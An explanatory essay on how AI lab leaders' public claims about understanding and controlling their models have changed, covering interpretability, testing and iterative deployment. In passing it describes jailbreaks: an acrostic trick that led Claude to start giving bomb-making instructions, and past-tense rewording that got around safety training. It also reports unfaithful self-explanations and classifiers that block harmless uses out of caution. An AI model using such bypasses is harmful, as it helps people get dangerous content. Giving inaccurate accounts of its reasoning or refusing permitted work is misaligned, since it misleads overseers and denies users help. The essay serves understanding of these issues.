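# How AI lab leaders' public claims about understanding their models have changed since 2016

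## What it means to understand or control a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These models are neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following instructions a person wrote. The labs' leaders have made statements that are hard to reconcile about whether anyone understands what happens inside them. In 2019 Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief technology officer, spoke of "this myth that neural nets are a black box" at a VentureBeat conference, according to VentureBeat. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings nobody understands. Two years later his cofounder Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "we don't understand how these neural networks work" in an interview for *Researchers are peering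 inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021).

The two men worked at the same company and spoke at the same 2019 event, so they probably meant different things by "understanding" rather than disagreeing about the facts. Most of what lab leaders have said on the subject since 2016 is unclear in the same way. Until it is clear what a given speaker was claiming to know, several questions can't be answered. Did lab leaders' claims change over the decade, or did different people speak on different occasions? Did the claims match the research of their day? Can testing a model stand in for understanding it? Did the claims influence regulators or funding for research into the inside of models?

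### How training produces a black box

A neural network consists of computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the total, and passes on the resulting number. The weights are learned through training rather than set by hand. In each training step, the network processes an example, and a program compares its output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This step is repeated an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word.

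*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, compared this process with ordinary software engineering, saying "you're sort of growing it."

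Training produces a very long list of numbers, and the makers can read every one of them, but that helps less than it seems to. In 2016 Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* made the distinction that still matters most here, that people can know everything about what a network is doing, since it is only a computer program, but very little about how or why. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, had over 60 million weights, and the computer scientist Jason Yosinski said that understanding the network would require some understanding of all of them. Current models have billions or trillions of weights.

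Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, and partly because they spread each fact over many connections instead of storing it in one place, as a database does. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (October 2016), the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compared this to human memory. He said the first digit of your phone number probably sits in a bunch of synapses in your brain, near the other digits, and no particular sequence of bits encodes it. Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues give much the same reason why researchers struggle to isolate the part of a model responsible for a given behaviour.

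Training can also produce a method that a model's makers never had in mind. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, taught a network to steer a Humvee by having it watch him drive. It did well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. According to Scientific American, Pomerleau found only after extensive testing that the network had been using the grass at the roadside as its guide, and the bridge had no grass. No line of the program he had written mentioned grass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly says that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

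### Five kinds of understanding, and control

A lab leader who says "we understand it" or "we don't" could mean any of five things. Control is separate from understanding, though speakers often conflate the two.

| What the speaker may mean | What someone who has it can do |
|---|---|
| Knowing the training | Describe the data, the method and the goal the makers used |
| Predicting overall performance | Say how often the model will succeed across many tasks |
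| Predicting a new case | Say what the model will do with a request nobody has tried |
| Giving a reason for one output | Offer a person an account of why this answer came out |
| Tracing the mechanism | Follow the computation from input to output, and change the output by changing a step |
| Control | Make the model behave as intended, correct it, or stop it |

If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners, its developer knows how it was trained to refuse. The lab collected examples of dangerous requests and rewarded refusals. Outsiders often don't know even this, because developers keep much about their data and methods private, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

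Developers can also predict a model's overall performance to some extent. Before training, they can use scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. After training, they can run an evaluation, which tests what the model does without looking inside it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models and found that the models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. A lab with figures like these can say roughly how often its chatbot will refuse requests of the kind it tested. Some capabilities still appear unexpectedly during training, even when developers know everything about the set-up.

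It is harder to predict whether a chatbot will refuse a particular request. Larsen gave each model each request twenty times, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each word. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. The model with the highest overall refusal rate, Qwen 3 8B, also had the largest share of requests with changing outcomes. Some of this variation doesn't show a lack of understanding, because when a model chooses words partly at random, even someone who fully understood it could only give the odds of each outcome. But between 5% and 12% of requests still changed outcome at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. Larsen attributes these changes to tiny differences in how the chips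 do arithmetic and to mistakes by the AI judge that labelled the answers.

In Larsen's tests, responses varied most for requests for copyrighted material and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, so a model would probably consistently refuse a plain question about poison gas, but it might not if the question were reworded. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

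Now suppose the chatbot adds that it declined because the fumes could kill someone. That is a sensible reason, but the model may have produced it separately from whatever led to the refusal. When researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But inside the model they found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Claude's explanation was low in faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning matches what actually produced its answer.

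Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal outcomes in four such models varied much less when the experimenters held one piece of reasoning fixed than when the reasoning could change between attempts. The written reasoning therefore helps cause the decision, but it may still leave out much of what drove it.

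Tracing the mechanism requires more. Anthropic did it for a milder kind of refusal, in which Claude declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts, and found that a "can't answer" pattern is on by default. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known answer" pattern, which switches the default off. When they artificially activated "known answer" for Batkin, Claude said, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Changing the behaviour by changing one part of the model distinguishes a traced mechanism from a merely plausible explanation. However, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needs hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

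Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A company can have a fair amount of control with little insight into the model. The refusal in the example, for instance, might not come from the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of separate programs, called classifiers, that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect one, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. This works without anyone knowing what Fable 5 would have computed. But the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses, "out of an abundance of caution", Anthropic says. A gentler tool is the system prompt, standing instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic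 found that safety instructions there improved how its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests.

Researchers can also partly understand why a safeguard failed without having fixed it. Researchers at Anthropic tricked Claude into spelling out "BOMB" from the first letters of four words, and it then began to give bomb-making instructions. They traced part of the cause to features that push the model to finish a grammatical sentence before refusing.

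A common summary of the labs' position, in Axios's words, is that the makers "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". Both halves may be true, but a leader who accepts both has not necessarily accepted that the lack of understanding causes the lack of control.

### Interpretability and explainability

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" cause similar confusion. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computation step by step. Explainability, the usual term in law and policy, means giving people a reason for a particular output, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism that produced it.

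In many countries, a bank that turns down a loan must by law say why, as the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani noted in Scientific American. The applicant wants an explanation they can read and, if necessary, dispute, and a diagram of neurons would be useless to them. But when the European Union proposed a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions, legislators did not specify what they meant by transparency, according to Nautilus.

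Researchers also disagreed about definitions. At a 2016 workshop on interpretability, members of a panel tried to define the term, and each gave a different definition. They agreed that an interpretable model must be simple but disagreed about what "simple" meant. Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it gave a particular output. Their definition, which describes a property rather than a field of research, includes part of what a lawyer would call explainability.

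The two groups differ most over what makes an explanation good enough. An official may be satisfied with a reason that is wrong about the computation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds rule-based systems for medicine and criminal justice, described the problem with after-the-fact explanations to Nautilus: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" The same article describes a medical centre in Pittsburgh that tried several kinds of software for judging which pneumonia patients could safely go home. One produced rules that people could read, including a rule that sent asthma patients home. Asthma patients in the records had done well, but only because the hospital always put them in intensive care. The neural networks were more accurate overall and had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading their weights.

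Lab leaders switch between the two vocabularies. According to VentureBeat, Sutskever used "explainability" at the 2019 conference to mean research into why networks make particular predictions, and he expected that a model's own command of language would one day help explain its decisions. The research he described is interpretability, though he used the lawyers' term for it, while having a model explain its decisions in language is closer to asking a chatbot for its reasons.

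### Who is speaking, and on what occasion

A lab leader is a founder, chief executive, president or chief scientist of a frontier lab, or the head of its parent company. Staff researchers do not count, however senior. For example, Gabriel Goh, who led the OpenAI team behind the research, told Kahn in the same article as Sutskever's remark that networks might be less incomprehensible than people think. His comment is good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believed in 2021, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the company's leaders. The same is true of papers that a lab publishes under its own name.

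The occasion of a claim matters almost as much as the speaker. Sworn oral testimony deserves great weight on matters of fact, such as what a company had tested or knew, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and an official transcript records both the question and the answer. It deserves less weight on small differences in wording, because the witness is answering on the spot. A prepared written statement is worded carefully, often with lawyers, so it is good evidence of what the company was willing to put on record but weaker evidence of what anyone privately thought. A signed essay is the best source for a leader's considered position, because the leader chooses the subject and has room to define terms and add qualifications. But essays are also written to persuade, sometimes in favor of policies that would suit the author's company.

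In an interview, someone else sets the terms. When Brockman spoke to VentureBeat (2018), the interviewer brought up the "black box" problem. Spoken remarks are also the most easily distorted by partial quotation. In a Scale AI transcript, Sutskever warns that proving theorems shows off a researcher's skill without necessarily moving the field forward. He then tells the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, that neural networks succeed "precisely because they're difficult to reason about mathematically". Without the warning, the quote sounds like an admission that nobody understands them.

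Social media posts and launch announcements are at least the leader's own words, but they are short and often promote a product. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" when he previewed the GPT-6 Astra model in 2026. A model's makers could understand every step of how it works and still not fully understand its effects on the world, so the statement is weak evidence for anything about the model's inner workings.

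The remarks of 2019 and 2021 carry about equal weight by these standards. Brockman spoke on a conference stage, Sutskever spoke to a reporter about new OpenAI research, and neither was under oath. A signed text by either man would carry more weight.

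## The view that research is opening the black box

Brockman's remark about a "myth" expresses the most hopeful position that lab leaders have taken. People who hold it think that neural networks are opaque because the science of studying them is young, and that researchers already have tools for looking inside them. They can hold this view even if no one understands today's models well, as long as they think that nothing about the models prevents understanding and that the research is making progress.

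### The case for optimism

The best argument for this view is that researchers can record every number a neural network computes, change any one of them, and run the same input again to see what difference the change makes. By comparison, neuroscientists cannot record the firing of every neuron in a living brain.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said neural networks are "only kind of a black box" and compares the work of understanding them to biology. He told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nothing pushed evolution to produce organisms that humans could understand, and that the same is true of training and neural networks. But the laws of physics and mathematics constrain both processes, and biologists have learned an enormous amount about living things without laws as elegant as those of physics.

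The field is also young and small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could work out what a network was doing. He credits Chris Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic, with one of the first systematic attempts to do so. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, estimates that in early 2025 interpretability had around 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. Those figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, slow progress may reflect a lack of effort as much as the difficulty of the problem.

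The tools sometimes work. In late 2024, many chatbots wrongly said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked for the cause in a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They had already recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model gave the wrong answer, they checked which neurons were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the summaries for those neurons mentioned the 11 September attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

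Yudkowsky writes that he started applauding when he watched the demonstration, but he and Soares are not optimists. They point out that anyone could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have said exactly what every number in it meant. That is far more than knowing roughly which subjects go with millions of positions in a network. Each new generation of models is also much more complex than the last, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will catch up at its current pace.

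Both sides therefore accept that researchers can learn some things about a model's internals. They disagree about whether the tools will improve faster than the models grow, and how much understanding would be enough. An optimist can reply that estimates of the difficulty have been wrong before, and by late 2026 some researchers were arguing that most individual neurons in a language model are readable after all. Nanda is more cautious than his remark about black boxes suggests. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he said that his team works on "mysterious black boxes that can do magical things" and that the idea of fully understanding a model hadn't really panned out.

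### What Brockman and Sutskever said

Nanda is a staff researcher. Among lab leaders, Brockman came closest to stating the optimistic view before ChatGPT, though he did not do so when an interviewer first gave him the chance.

In June 2018, just before Brockman testified to Congress, VentureBeat ended an interview with him by asking about bias in AI and the black-box problem. The interviewer said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might make the black-box problem worse, and asked if there was a way to combat this "before we end up with systems that are completely impenetrable?" Brockman replied that there was a continuum of problems from today's systems to tomorrow's. He said that even with good data, a system with the wrong goals could behave in surprising ways. He included how to make AI do what people intend, without bias, among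 the "open questions that are extremely important".

Asked about understanding, Brockman talked about control and didn't say whether anyone could see inside a neural network, or whether anyone needed to. He may not have been evading the question, since it combined bias and opacity and he addressed the half that OpenAI's safety researchers were working on. VentureBeat also edited the transcript, and there is an ellipsis in the middle of his answer, so he may have said more.

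In the interview, Brockman also said "We're in a bit of a fog" about whether the algorithms of the day would keep producing progress. He called the present "so poorly understood" while discussing the need for governments to measure how fast AI was advancing. Out of context, both remarks could be mistaken for admissions about the inner workings of models.

At the Transform conference in 2019, he called the black box a myth and then said, according to VentureBeat, "The hope is that we can understand why it's making the decisions". He said that with this understanding, people could make sure that a system would do what they expected, and then that it would benefit people.

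A myth is a false belief, so Brockman's words, taken literally, meant that people already understood neural networks. He could have cited the activation atlas, a way of picturing how the parts of an image classifier interact, which OpenAI and Google had released that March. But his other remarks that day don't fit this reading. He said OpenAI had built a language model "with capabilities that really surprised us" and had found it hard to judge what people would use it for. Hoping for an understanding of neural networks also implies that people didn't yet have it.

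Brockman was more likely denying a stronger claim, that neural networks are black boxes by nature and always will be. The "myth" would then be that understanding them is impossible, and the sentence about hope follows naturally. This reading also removes most of the conflict with Sutskever's admission of ignorance two years later, since people may be able to understand something they don't yet understand. But reporters sometimes join sentences that a speaker said minutes apart. If Brockman's two sentences were not adjacent, the case for this more modest reading is weaker, though the remark about surprising capabilities still supports it.

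Sutskever called explainability "an incredibly important question". He expected that, in the longer term, researchers would apply their tools to language models and models would help explain their own decisions.

Part of that has happened. Chatbots now give fluent reasons for their answers, though these can be as unfaithful as Claude's account of its addition. Transluce's method is closer to what Sutskever seems to have had in mind. It also used an AI to put the explanation into words, but that AI worked from measurements of the model's activity instead of the model's account of itself.

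### Hassabis and the comparison with the brain

Demis Hassabis, the cofounder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before starting the company in 2010. He uses the brain to explain why AI has to learn instead of following rules. In *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a Times Magazine profile (Whipple, 2018), he said that as an undergraduate at Cambridge he had disagreed with the department's logic-based approach to AI. He argued that "we don't know enough about knowledge in our own minds" to write it down as a set of rules.

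If he is right, some opacity is inherent in the method. People who can't state their own knowledge as rules shouldn't expect to find tidy rules in a machine that has learned something similar. Hassabis did not draw that conclusion in the interview, but Whipple comes close to it in the article, writing that the workings of AI programs can become as opaque to outsiders as our own brains.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Hassabis, who was a chess master at 13, had been studying its games. He said the program might move a knight six times to get it to the right square, and that a good enough player could almost feel it improving its position: "It's like being in the mind of AlphaZero."

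This is a real kind of understanding, but it comes entirely from watching the program's moves. Hassabis did not see the computation that produced them, so AlphaZero was still a black box in the ordinary sense. A strong player who studies enough games may learn to predict the program's next move, but this requires expertise, and the approach helps much less where no human is an expert. Whipple draws this contrast with protein folding, which DeepMind was also working on and where Hassabis had no such feel for what a good solution looked like.

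Five years later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, governments signed a statement in favour of giving the state a role in testing AI models, a different way of finding out about them. Hassabis and Amodei both backed it, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). If Anyone Builds It lists Hassabis among the chief executives who have acknowledged that the field doesn't understand current AI. It dates his acknowledgement to 2025 but doesn't quote him, so it is unclear which kind of understanding he thought was missing.

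Hassabis's 2026 statements are clearer about method. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says that responsible use of AI includes using the scientific method to understand AI, "its limitations, its capabilities, and its risks". He says developers should then use that understanding to set guardrails, and keep monitoring and studying those guardrails. He contrasts this with the hacker's habit of "building first and asking questions later", which he says has its place but is wrong for something as consequential as AI.

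That is close to saying that understanding must keep up with capability. But he wants to understand what models can do, where they fail and what harm they could cause, and a developer can learn a good deal about all three from tests. He doesn't say that anyone should be able to trace a model's computation before releasing it, or what a company should do when its understanding falls behind. Elsewhere in the conversation he says that Google DeepMind continues to "relentlessly push forward" both the scale of its models and new methods.

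Hassabis mostly describes the shortcomings of current AI as things it can't do. At Davos in January 2026, he named learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Speaking to Manyika, he added creativity and consistency. On consistency, he complains that a system able to solve Olympiad problems can get elementary maths wrong if someone rewords the question. This complaint does bear on understanding, because a maker who fully understood the system would know in advance which wording would cause the mistake.

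He also told Manyika that people call a great mathematician's leaps intuition because "we can't consciously access it or explicitly explain it". But there is still a process behind intuition, which he thinks an AI system could in principle model. An optimist about interpretability could likewise say that there is a process inside a neural network, even if no one can describe it yet. The comparison is less encouraging for Sutskever's idea that models will explain themselves, because if human experts can't explain how they do what they do best, a model's explanation of its own answer may also leave out the most important part.

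### The 2023 claim that the problem was solved

The boldest version of the view came from investors. At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that set out a plan for government guidelines on testing and approving AI models. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, wrote to him in early November to object. The firm also sent its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry into the technology. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, both texts stated that the black-box problem no longer existed. On 6 December, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim in slightly different words to a United States Senate forum (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

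| Part of the sentence | To President Biden and the House of Lords | To the Senate forum |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | "the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent" | "the reasoning behind their conclusions are not 'explainable'" |
| What had happened to it | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
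| What followed | "thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models" | "ensuring the integrity of open source code models" |

The change from "transparent" to "explainable" could matter because explainability is a weaker standard than tracing the mechanism, but nothing in Casado's statement suggests that he intended the distinction. Much of the rest is also reused. For example, the Lords submission warns Britain about China in nearly the same sentences that Casado used to warn the United States.

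The last part of the sentence shows why the firm needed the claim. It was defending open-source AI, which companies release for anyone to download and adapt. Casado argued that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people "pore over each line" looking for flaws. People can read ordinary code this way, but not a model's billions of weights. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?*, a legal commentary on the Lords committee's report, also notes that publishing a model's parameters doesn't demystify its decisions. Casado's comparison with software therefore depends on the black-box problem being solved.

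The firm could have made the weaker but true argument that open models let outsiders do interpretability research, as Transluce did with Llama. The Lords submission says that academics would struggle to contribute without such models. But this is an argument for letting people study the black box, and it assumes that models are not yet understood.

None of the texts named the advances. The best candidate is a result Anthropic had published in October 2023. Its researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a language model's internal activity into features. They recovered recognisable features, but the model had only one layer, while commercial chatbots have dozens.

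Few signatories of the letter to Biden ran an AI lab. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral; the programmer John Carmack, whose start-up aims to build artificial general intelligence; the economist Tyler Cowen; and two software chief executives, Amjad Masad of Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. LeCun has the best claim to be a lab leader, if Meta was a frontier lab in 2023. Mistral was new, and its models did not yet rival the largest. *Stars and Stripes* and *If Anyone Builds It* name no signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so it would be wrong to present the letter as the view of the leading labs.

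The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both OpenAI and Facebook, and that its cofounder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false," Nanda said, and he ruled out an innocent misreading of the research. He also called it "massively against the scientific consensus" (quoted in Lovely, *Lies and deception*). Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by a large group of researchers that included Nanda and members of Anthropic's interpretability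 team, surveyed what remained to be done.

These researchers have a reason to call the problem unsolved, since solving it would leave them without a field, but they have at least as much reason to advertise their successes. Even on the other side, Casado conceded within a year that the statement wasn't true, and Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

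Carmack's answer is a reason not to read much into the other signatures, including LeCun's. People sign a joint letter because they agree with its purpose, here opposition to the executive order, and they may pay little attention to a sentence in the middle. The governments that received the claim had no way of knowing this. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory wrote to the British or American government to correct it. Lovely found that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after retracting it.

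## The view that testing makes up for missing understanding

The head of Google said on American television that the industry hadn't solved the black-box problem, months before Andreessen Horowitz told governments that it had. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman have argued that nobody fully understands these models but that companies can still release them responsibly. In June 2025 Axios summarised the companies' argument as the claim that you don't need to fully understand a technology "to tame or trust it".

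The argument starts with things people already trust without understanding how they work. Patients let surgeons operate on them without knowing how a surgeon's brain works. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and blind people cross busy roads with guide dogs. In each case the trust rests on a record, such as exam results, clinical trials or years of safe crossings. A model can build a record much faster, because its makers can ask it a million questions, repeat any of them, and give the same test to the next version. If a good record justifies trusting a surgeon, a far longer one should justify trusting a model, and understanding its inner workings would be welcome but not required.

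Lab leaders rarely state this whole argument. In interviews they tend to compare models with people and leave the other steps implied. They also differ over what should replace knowledge of how a model works. Some point to its results over many cases, and others to its ability to give reasons when asked.

### Norvig and Hinton at Google

Peter Norvig, Google's research director, compared AI explanations with human ones in a talk at the University of New South Wales in Sydney on 22 June 2017. He said psychologists had found that people decide first and produce an explanation only when asked, and "that may not be the true explanation". He thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to get an answer and a second trained to explain it. Computerworld reported the talk the next day in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*.

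He preferred to check outputs. If a bank turned down his loan application and said he didn't have enough collateral, that might be the real reason, or the decision might have depended on his skin colour, and he couldn't tell which from the explanation. But someone who looked at the bank's decisions "over a wide variety of cases" could find a bias that no single decision would reveal.

This argument works well for discrimination, the problem Norvig chose, because it shows up as a pattern across many decisions that an auditor can find without examining the model's weights. But the auditor has to know which groups to compare. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia case, the neural networks' high overall accuracy could have hidden the danger to asthma patients. A failure that happens once in a million decisions may leave no pattern to find.

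Norvig told the Sydney audience that "it's good to have the explanation", but that explanations alone weren't enough. This was milder than the view attributed to him in Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017), that future computers shouldn't have to explain their thinking.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who was then also at Google, went further in a December 2018 interview with WIRED. He said it would be disastrous for regulators to insist that AI systems explain themselves, since people can't explain most of what they do either, and that regulators should judge the systems on their performance. In a later radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave the example of choosing the next word while writing. A person asked why a word came to mind can make up a story with "some element of truth but definitely not the whole story".

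Norvig and Hinton were senior researchers, not lab leaders. Their remarks show that people at Google knew the argument years before its chief executive used it, but not that the company had adopted it.

### Pichai on *60 Minutes*

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave his version to Scott Pelley of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, in a report broadcast in April 2023. Google had just released its chatbot, Bard. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the subject came up after Pelley described a Google program that had adapted to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". (One objection that AIwire (2023) printed was that the program most likely had been trained on Bengali.)

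Pichai said that everyone in the field called this aspect of AI a black box and that "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong." He added that researchers had some ideas and were getting better at understanding it. Pelley asked how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai said "Yeah," then said he didn't think "we fully understand how a human mind works either." AIwire's version omits the "Yeah," which may have been filler or may have conceded Pelley's point.

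The linguist Emily Bender called the comparison a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire. It is an incomplete answer to Pelley. People reasonably trust some things they don't fully understand, but they also reasonably distrust others, such as wolves, and the comparison doesn't show that Bard should be trusted.

Pichai gave better reasons earlier in the same broadcast, which the clip about the human mind leaves out. He said Google had launched Bard "as an experiment in a limited way" and was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. He argued that a slow release gave society time to get used to Bard, and that user feedback would help Google build stronger safety layers before it released more capable models.

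But the record Pichai could point to was short and not very good. During the CBS report, James Manyika, the Google executive, asked Bard about inflation, and it recommended five books. CBS checked days later and found that none of them existed. Pichai said such fabrications were expected and that no one in the field had solved the problem.

### Altman at Davos and in Geneva

Altman also made this comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. *Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024), the Forum's selection of his remarks, quotes him as saying "I can't look in your brain" to see why you think something. He said he could ask for your reasons, though, and "decide if that sounds reasonable to me or not". He expected that AI systems would "also be able to do the same thing", explaining their steps in ordinary language so that people could judge them without examining each connection inside.

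Altman thought people's explanations were good enough to build trust on, so a model's could be too. His prediction depends on that view of people, but Norvig and Hinton had considered people's explanations unreliable and thought observers should look at results instead. If Norvig was right about people, comparing models to them supports Altman's prediction much less than he wanted.

Altman's version works best where a listener can check the steps independently. A mathematical proof is valid whether or not it describes how its author found it. Claude was wrong about how it did an addition, but the schoolbook method it described does give the right sum. But a set of steps is little use for explaining why a model turned down a loan or refused a request unless the model followed them. Altman's version also requires the model to write down its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*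 reports that OpenAI has said GPT-6 Astra does so less often than earlier models.

On 30 May 2024, Altman spoke by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva. His interviewer was Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, which had made a product and content deal with OpenAI the day before. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* reported the deal and the recent departures of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI. The departures gave Altman particular reason to reassure people about safety.

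The fullest text of the interview is a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). It garbles some words, such as "Chat2BT" for ChatGPT, so small details of wording are uncertain. Thompson recalled Altman saying a year earlier that he would worry much less about AI if people could understand what was happening inside it, even in one neuron. Thompson then asked whether Altman had solved that problem.

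Altman said, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." He was excited about some of the research but said the work was far from finished. He thought that the more people could understand about what happens in the models, the better, and that this understanding could become part of a package for making and verifying safety claims.

Thompson asked whether not understanding the models was "an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models". Altman replied that nobody understands what happens in Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level", but people know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He said there were other ways to understand a system. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized", and that he had been surprised by how quickly the company had got them to a point where people generally considered them safe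 and robust.

This argument is more complete than Pichai's because it includes the record of models already in use. But Thompson had asked about new, more powerful models. Earlier in the interview, Altman had said he expected the next model to be "hugely better in some areas and surprisingly not as much better in others". A company can't rely on its last model's record in areas where the next one may improve unpredictably.

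A few minutes later, Thompson asked why OpenAI made its products seem so human. Altman said it was a mistake to assume that AI systems were human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations. "I always try to think of it as an alien intelligence," he said. This is compatible with his earlier comparison with people if he only meant to show that trust doesn't always require knowledge of neurons. But if a model is an alien intelligence, its ability to follow rules and explain itself is much weaker evidence of how it will behave than the same abilities are in a person.

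The exchange soon circulated in a rearranged form. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), an article on the Inquirer's technology site, puts the words "safe and robust" before Altman's comparison with the brain, though he said them after it. It also omits his claims that there are other ways to understand a system and that the models' behaviour is well characterised. Those claims were why he thought the comparison answered Thompson's question, and without them he seems to be changing the subject.

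### Releasing models in steps

OpenAI's way of building a record that people can trust is iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and correcting faults as they appear in use. Altman told the Geneva audience that he believed in it partly because "society does not work on a whiteboard in theory". People change what they do when a new technology arrives, so in his view nobody can work out all the problems beforehand.

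OpenAI made the same case in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, which described safety as a science that learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The reasoning depends on AI improving gradually. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI contrasted a world in which AI suddenly becomes powerful with one in which it improves continuously. If progress is continuous, the company argued, developers can make each new system safe by studying the one they already have.

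OpenAI traces the policy to GPT-2, a language model whose full version it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, an April 2026 statement, Altman calls this "a misplaced worry" that nevertheless led the company to discover iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the March 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting the past. He has a point about the sequence of events, since OpenAI released GPT-2 over several months, from the smallest version to the largest, which was already a form of iterative deployment. The lack of serious harm also doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI didn't know in advance how people would use the model.

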